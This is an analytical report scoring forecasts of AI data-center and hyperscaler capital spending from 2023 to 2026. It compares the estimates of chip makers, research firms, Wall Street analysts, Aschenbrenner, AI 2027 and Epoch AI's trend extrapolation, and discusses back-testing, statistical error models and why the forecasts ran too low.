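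Neither company loses much if its forecast is wrong. In its slides, AMD warns that results may differ materially from its forecasts and that it has no duty to update them unless the law requires it. Listed US companies routinely include such warnings, so this one isn't a sign of anything particular to AMD.

Even so, the chip makers' forecasts have been more accurate since the end of 2023. The 2027 errors in the first row below are calculated as if spending will match the latest AMD and Dell'Oro forecasts.

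| Published | Dell'Oro | Chip maker |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2023 | Over $500 billion of capex in 2027: about 160% too low | AMD, $150 billion of accelerators in 2027: about 190% too low |
| Winter 2023–24 | Over $200 billion of accelerated computing in 2028: reached in about 2025 | AMD, over $400 billion of accelerators in 2027: roughly on course |
| Early 2025 | Over $1 trillion of capex by 2029: likely in 2026 | Nvidia, $1 trillion by 2028: likely in 2026 |
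| Winter 2025–26 | $1.7 trillion of capex in 2030: since raised to over $3 trillion | Nvidia, $3–4 trillion on AI in 2030: too early to test |

The second row shows the clearest difference. Dell'Oro forecast spending on all AI-optimized computing, which should be at least as high as spending on the chips inside it, yet its figure for 2028 was half of AMD's chip forecast for 2027. In July 2025, Dell'Oro estimated that AI chips accounted for about a third of data center capex. A third of 2025 spending is about $238 billion, so the market reached Dell'Oro's 2028 level roughly three years early.

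It is less clear that AMD knew more than outside research firms. Its order book in December 2023 was too small to be the source of its $400 billion forecast. It had better information by 2026. AMD's *AAI 2026* (2026) lists a plan by Anthropic to install up to 2 GW of AMD chips, and OpenAI expects to expand its use of AMD systems throughout 2027. Chip makers learn about demand from such plans, which outside research firms see later or not at all.

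But a company that always forecasts high will also look accurate in a boom. Between 2023 and 2026, almost every forecast that missed was too low, so a bias toward high numbers improved accuracy. None of these forecasts has yet been through a downturn, when the same bias would reduce accuracy.

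## Forecasts by AI researchers and forecasting surveys

People who forecast AI itself, rather than the data-center market, published few estimates of total spending. The best-known estimates were higher than Wall Street's at the time but still too low on most measures. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expected worldwide AI investment to reach about $500 billion in 2026. It will probably be between $765 billion and $1 trillion.

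### Aschenbrenner's path to $8 trillion a year

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked at OpenAI on how to control AI systems much smarter than their human supervisors. In his 165-page essay *Situational Awareness*, he argued that AI could plausibly do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. By the time the essay appeared, he had founded an investment firm focused on artificial general intelligence (AGI), according to Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024), so he stood to gain if others believed his forecast.

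The spending figures come from the essay's chapter *IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*. The chapter compares them with US electricity production and with the output of the most advanced chips at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures most AI chips.

| Year | AI investment worldwide | Power needed, as a share of US electricity production | Chips needed, as a share of TSMC's 2024 advanced output |
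|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | about $150 billion | 1–2% | 5–10% |
| 2026 | about $500 billion | 5% | about 25% |
| 2028 | about $2 trillion | 20% | about 100% |
| 2030 | about $8 trillion | 100% | about 400% |

Aschenbrenner based his starting figure on Nvidia's data center revenue. It was approaching $25 billion a quarter, so customers would soon be spending $100 billion a year with Nvidia alone. Other companies also make AI chips, and close to half the cost of a data center goes on things such as the building, cooling and power. He therefore estimated $100 billion to $200 billion for 2024 and used the midpoint of $150 billion. His own inputs give a slightly higher figure, because he put Nvidia's share of a cluster's cost at slightly over 60%. At that share, $100 billion of Nvidia revenue means about $165 billion of total spending, before counting other companies' chips.

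The growth rate was more of a judgment. The computing power used to train the largest models had been growing about 3.2-fold a year. He expected total investment to grow more slowly, "let's say 2x/year", because the largest clusters would take a rising share of all chips. He then rounded down from exact doubling, which would turn $150 billion into $600 billion in 2026 and $9.6 trillion in 2030.

OpenAI's annualized revenue had doubled from $1 billion to $2 billion in the six months to February 2024. He extrapolated that pace and thought a company such as Google or Microsoft might earn $100 billion a year in revenue from AI by mid-2026, enough to justify much larger investments. Doubling every six months would have taken OpenAI's revenue past $25 billion by the end of 2025, but it reached about $20 billion. Investment still grew faster than he expected, so companies evidently did not need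 quite as much revenue as he assumed before they spent the money.

Aschenbrenner thought electric power would be the tightest limit, but argued that US natural gas could supply the power needed. He estimated that power plants for a 100-gigawatt cluster would cost about $100 billion, which is small compared with the trillion-dollar cost of the cluster itself.

### Scoring the 2026 figure

Whether $500 billion was a good forecast depends on what counts as AI investment. The outcomes below are estimates because the year is not over.

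| Measure of 2026 spending | Estimate | Error of the $500 billion forecast |
|---|---|---|
| IDC's AI infrastructure total | $487 billion | −3% |
| 75% of the big four's October guidance | about $548 billion | +10% |
| Goldman Sachs' model based on chip sales | $765 billion | +53% |
| Goldman Sachs' estimate of global AI investment | about $1 trillion | +100% |

Aschenbrenner's forecast almost exactly matches the April estimate by the market research firm IDC (2026). But IDC's total seems to cover mainly servers and storage, whereas Aschenbrenner included buildings and power. The 75% row uses the CreditSights estimate of AI's share and counts only the big four companies.

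The $765 billion figure is more comparable to Aschenbrenner's because Goldman Sachs calculated it in much the same way. Its model starts from what analysts expect Nvidia's data center business to earn, then adds the cost of the data centers and power the chips will require. Goldman Sachs' $1 trillion estimate is broader because it adds other companies around the world. Aschenbrenner described his figures as total world investment, so the true total is probably about 50% to 100% higher than he projected.

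Part of that error came from a starting level that was too low. Goldman Sachs puts cumulative AI investment since 2022 at $1.8 trillion by the end of 2026, which leaves about $800 billion for 2023 to 2025. Aschenbrenner's path totals roughly $500 billion for those three years, assuming 2023 spending was half of 2024's. Spending was therefore about 60% above his path even before 2026. The comparison is rough because Goldman Sachs subtracts what hyperscalers were already spending in 2022.

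The forecast looked more accurate a year after he published it. His path implies about $275 billion for 2025. Early that year the big four announced plans to spend more than $320 billion, perhaps three-quarters of it on AI, and with other companies' spending added, his forecast seemed about right. But by November the bank UBS estimated global AI capex for the year at $423 billion (*Robust fundamentals justify higher AI capex*, 2025), 54% above his path.

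Reviewers have mostly judged his infrastructure forecasts favorably, though on uneven evidence. AGI Friday's *Retrospective Book Review* (2025) found that none of his trend predictions looked particularly wrong. For the buildout, it cited an update that the Stargate project was on schedule, with OpenAI on track to have the full 10 gigawatts by the end of 2025. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts running by then, so the 10 gigawatts can only have referred to committed capacity.

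*Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026), which uses evidence up to May 2026, also concludes that most of his technology and infrastructure forecasts had come true or were on track, unlike most of his political ones. It gives him less credit for foresight, arguing that a reader of AMD's investor slides and the chip research firm SemiAnalysis could have worked out most of these technology and infrastructure forecasts. This is a fair point about spending, since Aschenbrenner himself checked his numbers against AMD's forecast of a $400 billion accelerator market in 2027, which he thought implied more than $700 billion of total AI spending.

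Stock analysts had access to the same slides, but he noted that they had recently expected Nvidia's revenue to reach only $120 billion to $130 billion in 2025. He called it obvious that the figure would be over $200 billion. According to ForkLog, it was $216 billion, about 73% above the midpoint of the analysts' range.

The later years of Aschenbrenner's projection are much harder to judge. Goldman Sachs expects global AI investment to rise from 0.9% of world GDP in 2026 to 1.4% in 2028. If world GDP grows by 5% a year in dollars, that would be about $1.7 trillion, not far below his $2 trillion. But his $8 trillion for 2030 is twice the top of Nvidia's range, and investment would have to grow 68% a year from $1 trillion in 2026 to reach it. The comparison also depends on how investment is defined. IDC expects its own total to pass $1 trillion by 2029, when Aschenbrenner's projection reaches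 about $4 trillion, so the measure most favorable to his projection for 2026 is the least favorable for 2029.

### The cost of one training run

AI researchers have often forecast the cost of training a single model, which is far less than industry capex. Renting the chips to train OpenAI's GPT-4, which finished training in 2022, would have cost about $100 million, an often-quoted figure. Aschenbrenner estimated that building the cluster cost about $500 million, based on 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips at $1 an hour each for two to three years. Hyperscalers spent $159 billion on capex in 2022, according to Vanguard, so the cluster would have been about 0.3% of their total.

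He forecast the cost of the largest cluster separately from worldwide AI investment. The largest cluster would cost tens of billions of dollars in 2026, hundreds of billions in 2028 and over $1 trillion in 2030. The "trillion-dollar cluster" in the chapter's title is therefore a single installation, while his $8 trillion figure covers all AI investment worldwide in 2030.

For 2026 he expected the largest cluster to have computing power equal to about one million of Nvidia's H100 chips. xAI's plan to expand Colossus 2 to about 1.4 million is in line with that. However, a company may not use its whole cluster to train one model. As of February 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thought that no leading company had done a substantially larger training run than the one for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released a year earlier. The group was very unsure, because companies rarely disclose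 this information. If it was right, the largest training run did not grow substantially during a year in which industry spending rose by more than half, and anyone estimating capex from the size of training runs would have missed the increase.

The same distinction applies to Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report *Biological Anchors*, probably the most influential AI forecast of its time. Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train an AI that could transform the world, and when a developer could afford it. One of her inputs was how fast spending on the largest training run would grow. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a February 2026 retrospective, described Cotra and Tom Davidson, who updated the model in 2023, as "pretty close on willingness to spend". It attributed the error in their dates mainly to algorithmic efficiency, which improved by about 200% a year instead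 of the 30% Cotra had assumed.

The retrospective also credits them with more or less predicting the data center buildout, which seems too generous. Much of the buildout is for running models for customers, and Cotra's input covered only training. Cotra and Davidson also expected computation to grow only about 2.8-fold a year (3.6-fold after adjusting for better algorithms), while Epoch AI later measured 3.6-fold without that adjustment. A gap of about 30% a year compounds to nearly fourfold in five years, although some of it came from longer training runs, which their models left out, rather than higher spending.

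### AI 2027's spending assumptions

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI surpasses humans at nearly everything by the end of 2027. Its spending figures are in a supplement by Romeo Dean, *Compute Forecast* (2025).

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI data center spending worldwide | $110 billion | $270 billion | $400 billion | $600 billion | $1 trillion |
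| Leading AI company's compute cost | $1.8 billion | $6 billion | $16 billion | $40 billion | $100 billion |

Dean started from what factories could make, whereas Aschenbrenner had started from sales. The scarcest inputs were high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, the step that connects a chip to its memory. Suppliers planned to expand both by about 60% a year. Dean thought they would beat those plans and double output, but he lowered his growth estimate to 65% a year to account for increasingly difficult manufacturing. Chips were also improving by 35% a year, so he expected the world's stock of AI computing power to grow 2.25-fold each year.

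Dean also expected the cost of owning one H100's worth of computing to fall from $25,000 in 2025 to $20,000 in 2026. Multiplying $20,000 by the 25 million H100-equivalents that factories would make in 2026 gives $500 billion. The spending total in the table is $100 billion higher, so it must include something beyond that year's chips.

UBS's estimate for 2025 was only 6% above the $400 billion forecast. That accuracy is not very impressive, because the big four had already announced most of their plans for the year and Dean used them to estimate each company's share. For 2026, spending will be 28% above the forecast if Goldman Sachs' chip-based model is right, and 67% above it if global investment reaches $1 trillion. IDC's measure implies about $318 billion for 2025 and is about 20% below Dean's forecast in both years. Dean's growth rate for 2026 (50%) is very close to IDC's (53%).

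The forecast of the leading company's costs is easier to test, because Dean modeled that company on OpenAI. OpenAI plans to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple the 2025 amount according to Epoch AI. The $16 billion forecast for 2025 was therefore almost exact, while the planned spending for 2026 is 25% above the $40 billion forecast. But another part of the supplement, on how the company would use its computing power, gives lower figures of $12.5 billion for 2025 and $30 billion for 2026. OpenAI's planned spending for 2026 is 67% above that lower figure.

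The self-assessment *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that overall AI progress was running at about 65% of the pace the scenario had described, but that compute growth was "mostly on pace", with the possible exception of the largest training run. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions concerned compute. Counting all 15 equally raised the average pace to 75%, so compute was among the scenario's best forecasts.

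If anything, that grade may be too low. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* lists an Epoch AI finding that the world's AI computing capacity was doubling every seven months, or growing about 3.3-fold a year, well above Dean's 2.25-fold. When the AI Futures Project repeated the exercise in August 2026, it dropped the compute predictions for late 2025 as out of date. One of the forecasters, Brendan Halstead, had become more bullish about AI capex since December.

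### Surveys and public predictions

Surveys of AI forecasters have mostly asked about test scores, risks and revenue. The AI Digest, a website that explains AI trends, surveyed 421 people at the start of 2025. Its only question about money was about the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of the year. The median forecast was $16 billion. The actual figure was $30.4 billion, 90% higher, according to Epoch AI.

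Some of this error came from the survey, which gave respondents a starting figure of $4.7 billion that was out of date for OpenAI. The true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to grow two- or threefold, but it grew 4.8-fold. Tripling the correct starting figure gives $19.2 billion, and the actual outcome was 58% higher than that.

This is only indirect evidence about capex. Companies build data centers partly because of revenue, and people who followed AI closely did not foresee how fast revenue would grow. The AI Futures Project says the 2026 edition covered test scores, revenue, public opinion and how much AI speeds up research, so it will not directly test spending forecasts either.

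The journalist Timothy B. Lee gave a 75% chance that Big Tech would spend more than $500 billion on capex in 2026, according to *AI Forecasting*. The big four had passed that amount by the end of September. However, the threshold was low, since Wall Street's consensus for the big five was already about $540 billion in January, and $500 billion would have been only about 20% more than hyperscalers spent in 2025. Lee's 75% therefore looks too cautious in hindsight, although one correct forecast cannot show whether it was the right probability.

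### Whether expecting fast progress helped

A fair comparison matches forecasts by the date they were made, since later forecasters knew more. The table compares each forecast for 2026 with the best current estimate of the quantity it predicted. For worldwide AI spending, that estimate is Goldman Sachs' range of $765 billion to $1 trillion.

| Published | Forecaster | Forecast for 2026 | What it covers | Error |
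|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Aschenbrenner | $500 billion | AI investment worldwide | +53% to +100% |
| July 2024 | Dell'Oro | $496 billion, implied | All data center capex worldwide | about +102% |
| Start of 2025 | Wall Street consensus | about $314 billion | Big five capex | +153% |
| April 2025 | Dean | $600 billion | AI data centers worldwide | +28% to +67% |
| November 2025 | UBS | $571 billion | AI capex worldwide | +34% to +75% |
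| December 2025 | Wall Street consensus | $527 billion | Big five capex | +51% |

In mid-2024 Aschenbrenner expected about as much spending on AI alone as Dell'Oro expected on data centers of every kind. Dean's forecast was closer to actual spending than the one UBS made seven months later, after three more rounds of company results. Analysts began to include Microsoft's leases in 2026, which somewhat inflates the consensus errors, but not by enough to change the ranking of forecasts for the earlier dates. So the two forecasters who expected the fastest AI progress predicted spending more accurately than most professionals who made estimates at about the same time.

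Two forecasts are a very small sample, and people remember these two partly because they came close. Many others expected AI to advance quickly but gave no figure for investment, and people rarely go back to check forgotten forecasts. Aschenbrenner's essay also contains dozens of predictions, so a sympathetic reader can easily find some that look accurate. The boom also favored anyone who forecast high, including the chip makers.

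The AI Digest survey avoids some of this because it counted every respondent, including those who turned out to be wrong. Half of them expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Respondents who expected such machines later did slightly better across the survey's questions, but the difference was not statistically significant. Most of the questions had nothing to do with money, so this is weak evidence about capex, but it suggests that short timelines alone don't indicate much forecasting skill.

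Cotra's 2020 report centered its forecast for transformative AI on the 2050s, far later than Aschenbrenner or Dean did, but its assumption about spending growth held up reasonably well. She also came third in the AI Digest survey. Like Aschenbrenner, she measured how fast the inputs to AI were growing and assumed that the growth would continue for years.

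## How well extending the trend would have done

Extending the previous year's growth rate would have predicted hyperscaler capex to within about 10% in 2025 and, on current estimates, in 2026. Wall Street's estimates from the start of those years were too low by about 40%. But in 2024, when spending rose steeply after a flat year, the same method would have been less accurate than Wall Street's estimates.

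Trend extrapolation uses no information about AI, company plans or the economy, so its accuracy shows how much of the boom anyone could have predicted from past spending alone.

### A straight line through the logarithm

Spending that grows by the same percentage every year makes an ever steeper curve on an ordinary chart, so it is hard to judge by eye whether growth is steady. Logarithms turn the curve into a straight line. If spending starts at A and grows at a yearly rate g, then after t years:

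spending = A × (1 + g)^t

log(spending) = log(A) + t × log(1 + g)

The slope of the line is log(1 + g), which gives the growth rate. Real figures never lie exactly on a line, so forecasters usually choose the line with the smallest sum of squared vertical distances to the points, a method called ordinary least squares. On a logarithmic scale, equal distances mean equal percentages, so a 5% gap in 2023 counts as much as a 5% gap in 2025, even though quarterly spending almost quadrupled in between.

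Epoch AI fitted an exponential trend to the big five's quarterly capex from the second quarter of 2023 (the first full quarter after OpenAI released GPT-4) to the end of 2025. The trend grows by 72% a year, with a 90% interval of 66% to 78%. This is equivalent to 14.5% a quarter, or doubling about every 15 months. Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4's release* extended the trend to get $770 billion for 2026, and noted that the companies and Wall Street analysts both expected slower growth.

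Epoch projected spending from a line fitted to past quarters, not from the latest figure. The big five spent $140.6 billion in the last quarter of 2025, when the line stood at about $135 billion, so Epoch's projection for the next quarter was only 10% above what the companies had just spent. Using a fitted line makes the projection less sensitive to one unusual quarter, but slower to respond when growth changes.

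The growth rate depends little on how Epoch AI measures capex. When Epoch later counted only cash purchases and added the first quarter of 2026, the rate was about 70%. Epoch described its projections as "simple extrapolations of the existing trends", not as considered forecasts.

### The first three quarters of 2026

A projection published in advance is a much better test than a line drawn through figures that already exist. In February 2026 Epoch AI projected that the big five would spend $155.1 billion in the first quarter. They spent $156.1 billion, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), so the projection was less than 1% too low.

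Some of that accuracy was luck. If Epoch calculated its 90% interval in the standard way, the interval's width implies that quarterly spending typically differed from the trend line by about 5%. A 90% range for the first quarter that accounted for both this scatter and uncertainty about the line itself would have been roughly $139 billion to $173 billion.

Company reports allow a rough check on the next two quarters.

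| Quarter of 2026 | Trend | Spent by the big five | Forecast error |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–March | $155 billion | $156 billion | +1% |
| April–June | $178 billion | about $186–195 billion | +5% to +10% |
| July–September | $203 billion | about $239 billion | +17% |

For the second quarter, Fitzgerald counted almost $172 billion at the big four. Adding Oracle's average of $14 billion a quarter over its last fiscal year would bring the total for the big five to $186 billion, which is probably too low because Oracle's spending was rising. In the first quarter, Epoch's figure for the big five was about $23 billion higher than Fitzgerald's for the big four, and the same gap in the second quarter would give $195 billion.

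Fitzgerald counted $210 billion for the third quarter. Oracle spent $28.5 billion in its nearest fiscal quarter, June to August, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Oracle Q1 FY2027* (2026). The sum is approximate because Fitzgerald and Epoch treat Meta's leases differently. It would have been higher still without Microsoft's July accounting change.

The 90% range for the third quarter, calculated as before, would have been about $181 billion to $229 billion, and spending exceeded it. Growth may have sped up, but much of the excess came from Amazon, whose capex rose 44% in a single quarter. Capex at its cloud business rose 18%, much closer to the trend. If Amazon as a whole had grown at the trend rate, the big five would have spent about $223 billion, inside the range. Amazon's full-year forecast also implies a sharp drop in the fourth quarter, so the third may turn out to be an outlier.

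Full-year spending will probably also exceed the trend, though by less. October guidance implies that the big four will spend about $205 billion to $225 billion in the fourth quarter, including more than $50 billion at Microsoft (陆, 2026, *微软最新财报出炉*). Oracle expects capex of $90 billion to $95 billion for the fiscal year that ends in May 2027 (龙, *甲骨文电话会*). It has already spent $28.5 billion of that, which leaves about $21 billion for each remaining quarter. The big five would then spend roughly $810 billion to $840 billion in 2026, or 5% to 9% more than Epoch's $770 billion.

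The nearest comparison is *Hyperscaler Capex 2026 Estimates* (Chalfin and Pugh, 2025), which in November 2025 forecast that the same five companies would spend $602 billion in 2026, up 36% from 2025. That implies about $443 billion for 2025, while Epoch's line implies $448 billion, so the two forecasts start from nearly the same level. Spending in 2026 will probably be 35% to 40% above the $602 billion forecast.

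Epoch had one more quarter of results to work from, but analysts had those results too in February, along with the companies' new guidance. Their consensus for the year was then $667 billion, and by August they had raised it by 19%, or about 14% after allowing for Microsoft's leases. So far, a line fitted to past spending alone has predicted 2026 spending better than analysts who knew the companies' plans.

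### A yearly back-test from 2020

Three quarters from one boom provide only a weak test. A back-test extends it by applying the forecasting method to earlier years, using only the figures a forecaster would have had at the time. Vanguard's yearly figures for hyperscaler capex start with $97 billion for 2020 and $131 billion for 2021, and the table below includes the later years.

Vanguard does not name the companies. Its 2025 figure matches Platformonomics' total for the big four with finance leases, but its 2024 figure is $10 billion lower than Platformonomics'. The series more likely shows the big five's cash purchases. Wall Street's estimates imply about $412 billion for those purchases in 2025. Vanguard's 2026 figure, $777 billion, also lies between the June and August consensus estimates for the big five. Its chart lists that figure as actual spending, but it must be an estimate because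 the year is not over.

The table shows what two simple rules would have predicted. The first assumes that spending will grow at its average yearly rate since 2020. That rate was about 17% from 2020 to 2023, so the rule gives $180 billion for 2024. The second assumes that the latest year's growth will repeat. Spending fell by 3% in 2023, so this rule gives $149 billion for 2024. The last column applies the growth that Wall Street expected at the start of each year to the same series, so its 2026 figure is a little higher than the published consensus of $540 billion.

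| Year | Spent | Average growth since 2020 | Latest year's growth | Wall Street consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $159 billion | $177 billion (−10%) | $177 billion (−10%) | – |
| 2023 | $154 billion | $204 billion (−24%) | $193 billion (−20%) | – |
| 2024 | $241 billion | $180 billion (+34%) | $149 billion (+62%) | $185 billion (+30%) |
| 2025 | $416 billion | $303 billion (+37%) | $377 billion (+10%) | $289 billion (+44%) |
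| 2026 | $777 billion (estimate) | $557 billion (+40%) | $718 billion (+8%) | $562 billion (+38%) |

At the start of 2024, extending the average growth since 2020 would have given about the same error as the consensus, and extending the latest year's growth would have given twice that error. The yearly figures did not yet show the break in the trend. Once they included 2024, extending the latest year's growth worked well. Its error for 2026 may be smaller than 8%, because the $777 billion probably includes some Microsoft leases that the earlier figures leave out. Subtracting $35 billion for them, roughly the total of Microsoft's leases and unpaid equipment in 2025, would reduce the error to about 3%.

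Even a much more cautious rule, expecting each year's dollar increase to match the previous year's, would have beaten the consensus in those two years. Spending rose by $87 billion in 2024, so the rule's forecast for 2025 would have been 27% too low. Its forecast for the following year would have been 31% too low.

For 2024 to 2026, the average size of the error is 27% for extending the latest year's growth and 37% for the consensus. That ranking rests on three forecasts, two of them from the same boom. The method also errs in the other direction. For 2022 and 2023, both rules extended the strong growth of 2021 into weaker years and were up to 24% too high.

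Repeating the latest growth rate will always miss the first year of a change in growth. Growth rose from 56% in 2024 to 73% in 2025 and an estimated 87% in 2026, so the rule's forecasts were all too low. In the first year of a slowdown, its forecast will be too high, and the error will be larger if growth was faster beforehand.

### Where the data begin

The starting year affects the forecast more than the formula does. A least-squares line through Vanguard's figures for 2020 to 2025 rises 30% a year and gives $440 billion for 2026, barely more than the companies spent in 2025. The same method applied only to 2023 to 2025 gives growth of 64% a year and a forecast of $673 billion. The 2026 total is 77% above the first forecast and 15% above the second.

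This would have been hard to know in advance. A line fitted to 2020 through 2023 gives $197 billion for 2024, an error of 22%, which was smaller than the consensus error. Someone who had tested different ranges of years at that point would have had no reason to drop the earlier ones.

Epoch's window starts with the release of GPT-4. That is a sensible date because Epoch took it from the history of AI and did not search for the quarter that gave the best fit. But Epoch chose it after seeing the boom, and it falls in the flat year just before spending took off. At the end of 2023, a window with that start would have held only three quarters of data.

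Some forecasters based their predictions on a longer history. In April 2025, *Why Hyperscaler Capex Could Drop in 2026* (Jander, 2025) predicted a fall of 20% to 30% in 2026, "based on historical norms", as the companies absorbed what they had bought. Applied to their actual 2025 spending, that gives $291 billion to $333 billion for 2026, less than half of the likely total. The argument had some support, since capex had paused in 2023 after two years of growth. A forecaster who had expected that pause would have beaten both rules in the table.

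US national accounts show the same break in a broader measure. Business spending on computers, telecoms equipment and data center buildings is more than double its stable trend from before ChatGPT, according to Klein (2026), in *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom*. An extrapolation from 2022 would therefore have captured less than half of it. This spending was equivalent to 2.5% of US output in the third quarter of 2026, against an average of 1.3% from 2009 to 2024. Business spending on software has kept growing at its old pace, so the same extrapolation would have worked there, but past growth alone could not have shown which of the two would leave its trend.

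Klein finds that most of the acceleration came after the end of 2024. So even a forecaster who used only data from ChatGPT's release onward would have had two years of comparatively slow growth in this measure.

### Solar power and the cost of technologies

Energy forecasting has a much longer record of official projections that simple trends would have beaten, and solar power is the best-known case. Through the 2000s and 2010s, the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy policy, repeatedly showed yearly solar installations leveling off near the rate at the time in the main scenario of its *World Energy Outlook*. Yearly installations instead rose from about 17 gigawatts in 2010 to about 140 gigawatts in 2020.

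The IEA defends these scenarios by saying that they show what would follow from policies governments have already adopted or announced, and were never forecasts. Growth in the scenarios therefore tends to slow after the announced policies end. Analysts' capex estimates have a similar weakness, because projected growth slows after company guidance ends.

Solar is also an example of how simple extrapolation can go wrong. The world's solar capacity grew by roughly 40% a year in the 2000s and reached about 40 gigawatts at the end of 2010. Another ten years at that rate would have brought it to about 1,160 gigawatts, about 50% more than the actual 2020 figure of about 760 gigawatts. The IEA's scenarios from around 2010 were much further off, at several times too low.

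A more systematic test comes from J. Doyne Farmer and François Lafond, who study technological change at the University of Oxford. In *How Predictable Is Technological Progress?* (2016) they took historical costs for 53 technologies and pretended to stand at many different points in the past. From each point they extended the average rate of improvement and compared the result with what happened. Their main interest was in how large the errors would be. In the simplest version of their model, the logarithm of cost moves by an average step each year plus a random shock, and the expected size of the error follows from this formula:

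variance of the error = σ² × (τ + τ²/m)

Here σ measures how much the yearly steps varied, τ is the number of years ahead, and m is the number of past steps averaged. The first term in the brackets grows because each future year adds its own shock. The second grows faster because any error in the average step repeats every year. Farmer and Lafond found that a version of this model that also allowed shocks in neighboring years to be correlated described actual forecast errors well across very different technologies.

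Under the formula, Vanguard's yearly data support only imprecise forecasts. The five growth rates from 2021 to 2025 range from −3% to +73%, which makes σ about 0.23 on a logarithmic scale. The central forecast for 2026 is the $557 billion in the table, with a 90% range of roughly $330 billion to $940 billion. Five years ahead, the range would extend from about 1/4.6 of the central forecast to 4.6 times it.

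The ranges implied by Epoch's fit are much narrower, about 12% either way for the third quarter of 2026, mostly because Epoch fitted only data from the boom. Its range is right if growth continues at the same rate as since 2023. The wider range is closer to the real uncertainty if growth can change as abruptly as it did between 2023 and 2024.

In *Comparing Expert Elicitation and Model-Based Probabilistic Technology Cost Forecasts for the Energy Transition*, Meng, Way, Verdolini and colleagues (2021) compared experts' earlier predictions of what energy technologies would cost in 2019 with forecasts from simple statistical models that used only data available beforehand. The models' ranges contained the true cost more often than the experts' ranges did, but both the models and the experts mostly underestimated how far costs would fall.

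Capex has followed a similar pattern since 2024, with analysts' forecasts far too low and extrapolation too low by a smaller margin. Both energy studies give some reason to think this is more than a coincidence, but they tested many technologies over many years, including some that progressed slowly, and the capex record lacks that breadth. However, Farmer and Lafond left out technologies that showed no clear improvement, which makes trends look somewhat more dependable than they are.

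### Why spending is harder to extrapolate than cost

Costs fall as manufacturers learn, and manufacturers rarely lose that knowledge. The price of a solar panel can rise for a year or two when materials are scarce, but the industry still knows how to make it. Nothing comparable keeps capex from falling, because a company's management can simply decide to cut it, as happened at both Meta and Amazon in 2023.

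The capex total also depends on only five companies, whereas thousands of companies and laboratories contribute to the cost of solar power, and their successes and failures partly cancel out. The five compete for the same customers and watch one another closely, so if one changed course, the others might well follow. A model that treats each year's surprise as an independent shock would therefore understate the risk.

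Solar installations are a closer parallel to capex than solar costs are, since someone has to decide to pay for them. But the IEA measured installations in gigawatts, and as panels became much cheaper, buyers could install far more each year without a proportional increase in spending. Capex is measured in dollars, so it also rises when components become more expensive. Amazon's $20 billion increase in July, which it attributed to memory prices, pushed expected spending for 2026 further above Epoch's line for a reason unrelated to how much Amazon was building.

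Rising capex also has to be financed, whereas a cost can fall by the same percentage for decades without reaching any obvious limit. Epoch estimates that the big five's cash from operations has grown by only about 23% a year, so they cannot sustain 70% annual growth in capex for long with their own money.

Over a few quarters, though, spending can be steadier than these differences suggest. Companies order equipment and sign construction contracts well in advance, so they have already committed much of a quarter's capex by the time it starts. This is probably one reason Epoch's first-quarter projection came so close.

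That steadiness may be weakening at Microsoft. The company can quickly cut spending on short-lived assets such as processors, which made up about 75% of its capex in the third quarter of 2026, compared with half in the same quarter of 2025, according to 财联社's *微软，业绩全面超预期* (2026). Extending the trend would miss a sudden cut until after it had happened.

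## Why most estimates were too low

Most estimates of AI data-center spending were too low because forecasters expected growth to slow while it was speeding up. A jump in computer memory prices made the errors for 2026 larger. If the August consensus is right, Wall Street's January estimate of the big five's 2026 capex was about $220 billion too low, after allowing for Microsoft's leases. Higher component prices probably account for a third to a half of that shortfall.

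### Slow updating

If forecasters used all the information they had, nobody could predict the direction of their next revision, because any reason to expect a higher figure next month would already have raised this month's. They would revise down about as often as up.

TrendForce repeatedly raised its forecast for 2026. In October 2025 it expected the capex of eight large cloud companies to grow 24% that year. TrendForce's *CSP CapEx Expected to Exceed US$600 Billion in 2026* (2025) raised this to 40% a month later, and *Combined CapEx of Top Eight CSPs to Exceed $710 Billion in 2026* (2026) raised it to 61% in February. Later editions, which added ByteDance to the group, forecast 79% in May, 90% and then 98% in August, and 106% in October. If each revision were as likely to go down as up, the chance of six increases in a row would be 1 in 64.

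The economists Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2015), in *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process*, developed a way to measure this kind of delay, which they call information rigidity. Suppose the average forecast is a blend of what a fully informed forecaster would say and the previous average forecast:

new forecast = (1 − λ) × fully informed forecast + λ × previous forecast

Here λ is the degree of rigidity. At zero, forecasters take in all the news at once. Rearranging the equation gives a relationship that economists can test:

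outcome − new forecast = β × (new forecast − previous forecast) + surprise

where β = λ ÷ (1 − λ), and the surprise is news that nobody could have had at the time. If β is positive, a forecast that has just gone up is usually still too low.

In the 2010 working-paper version, Coibion and Gorodnichenko estimated β by fitting a regression line relating errors to revisions. For US inflation forecasts from 1969 to 2010 they got 1.23, with a standard error of 0.50. This implies a λ of about 0.55, meaning that forecasters gave new information less than half the weight it deserved. For example, if the previous average forecast was 500 and a fully informed forecaster would say 700, the new average would be 590. The revision would be 90 and the remaining error 110, or about 1.2 times the revision.

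This pattern can arise because some forecasters have not yet seen the news, or because all of them have seen it but cannot tell how much of it is noise. Avoiding large changes to protect a reputation for consistency would lead to the same equation. Coibion and Gorodnichenko doubt that reputation is the main cause in inflation forecasts, since consumers' forecasts show similar rigidity even though nobody grades them. Reputation may matter more for stock analysts, who have to explain each new estimate to clients.

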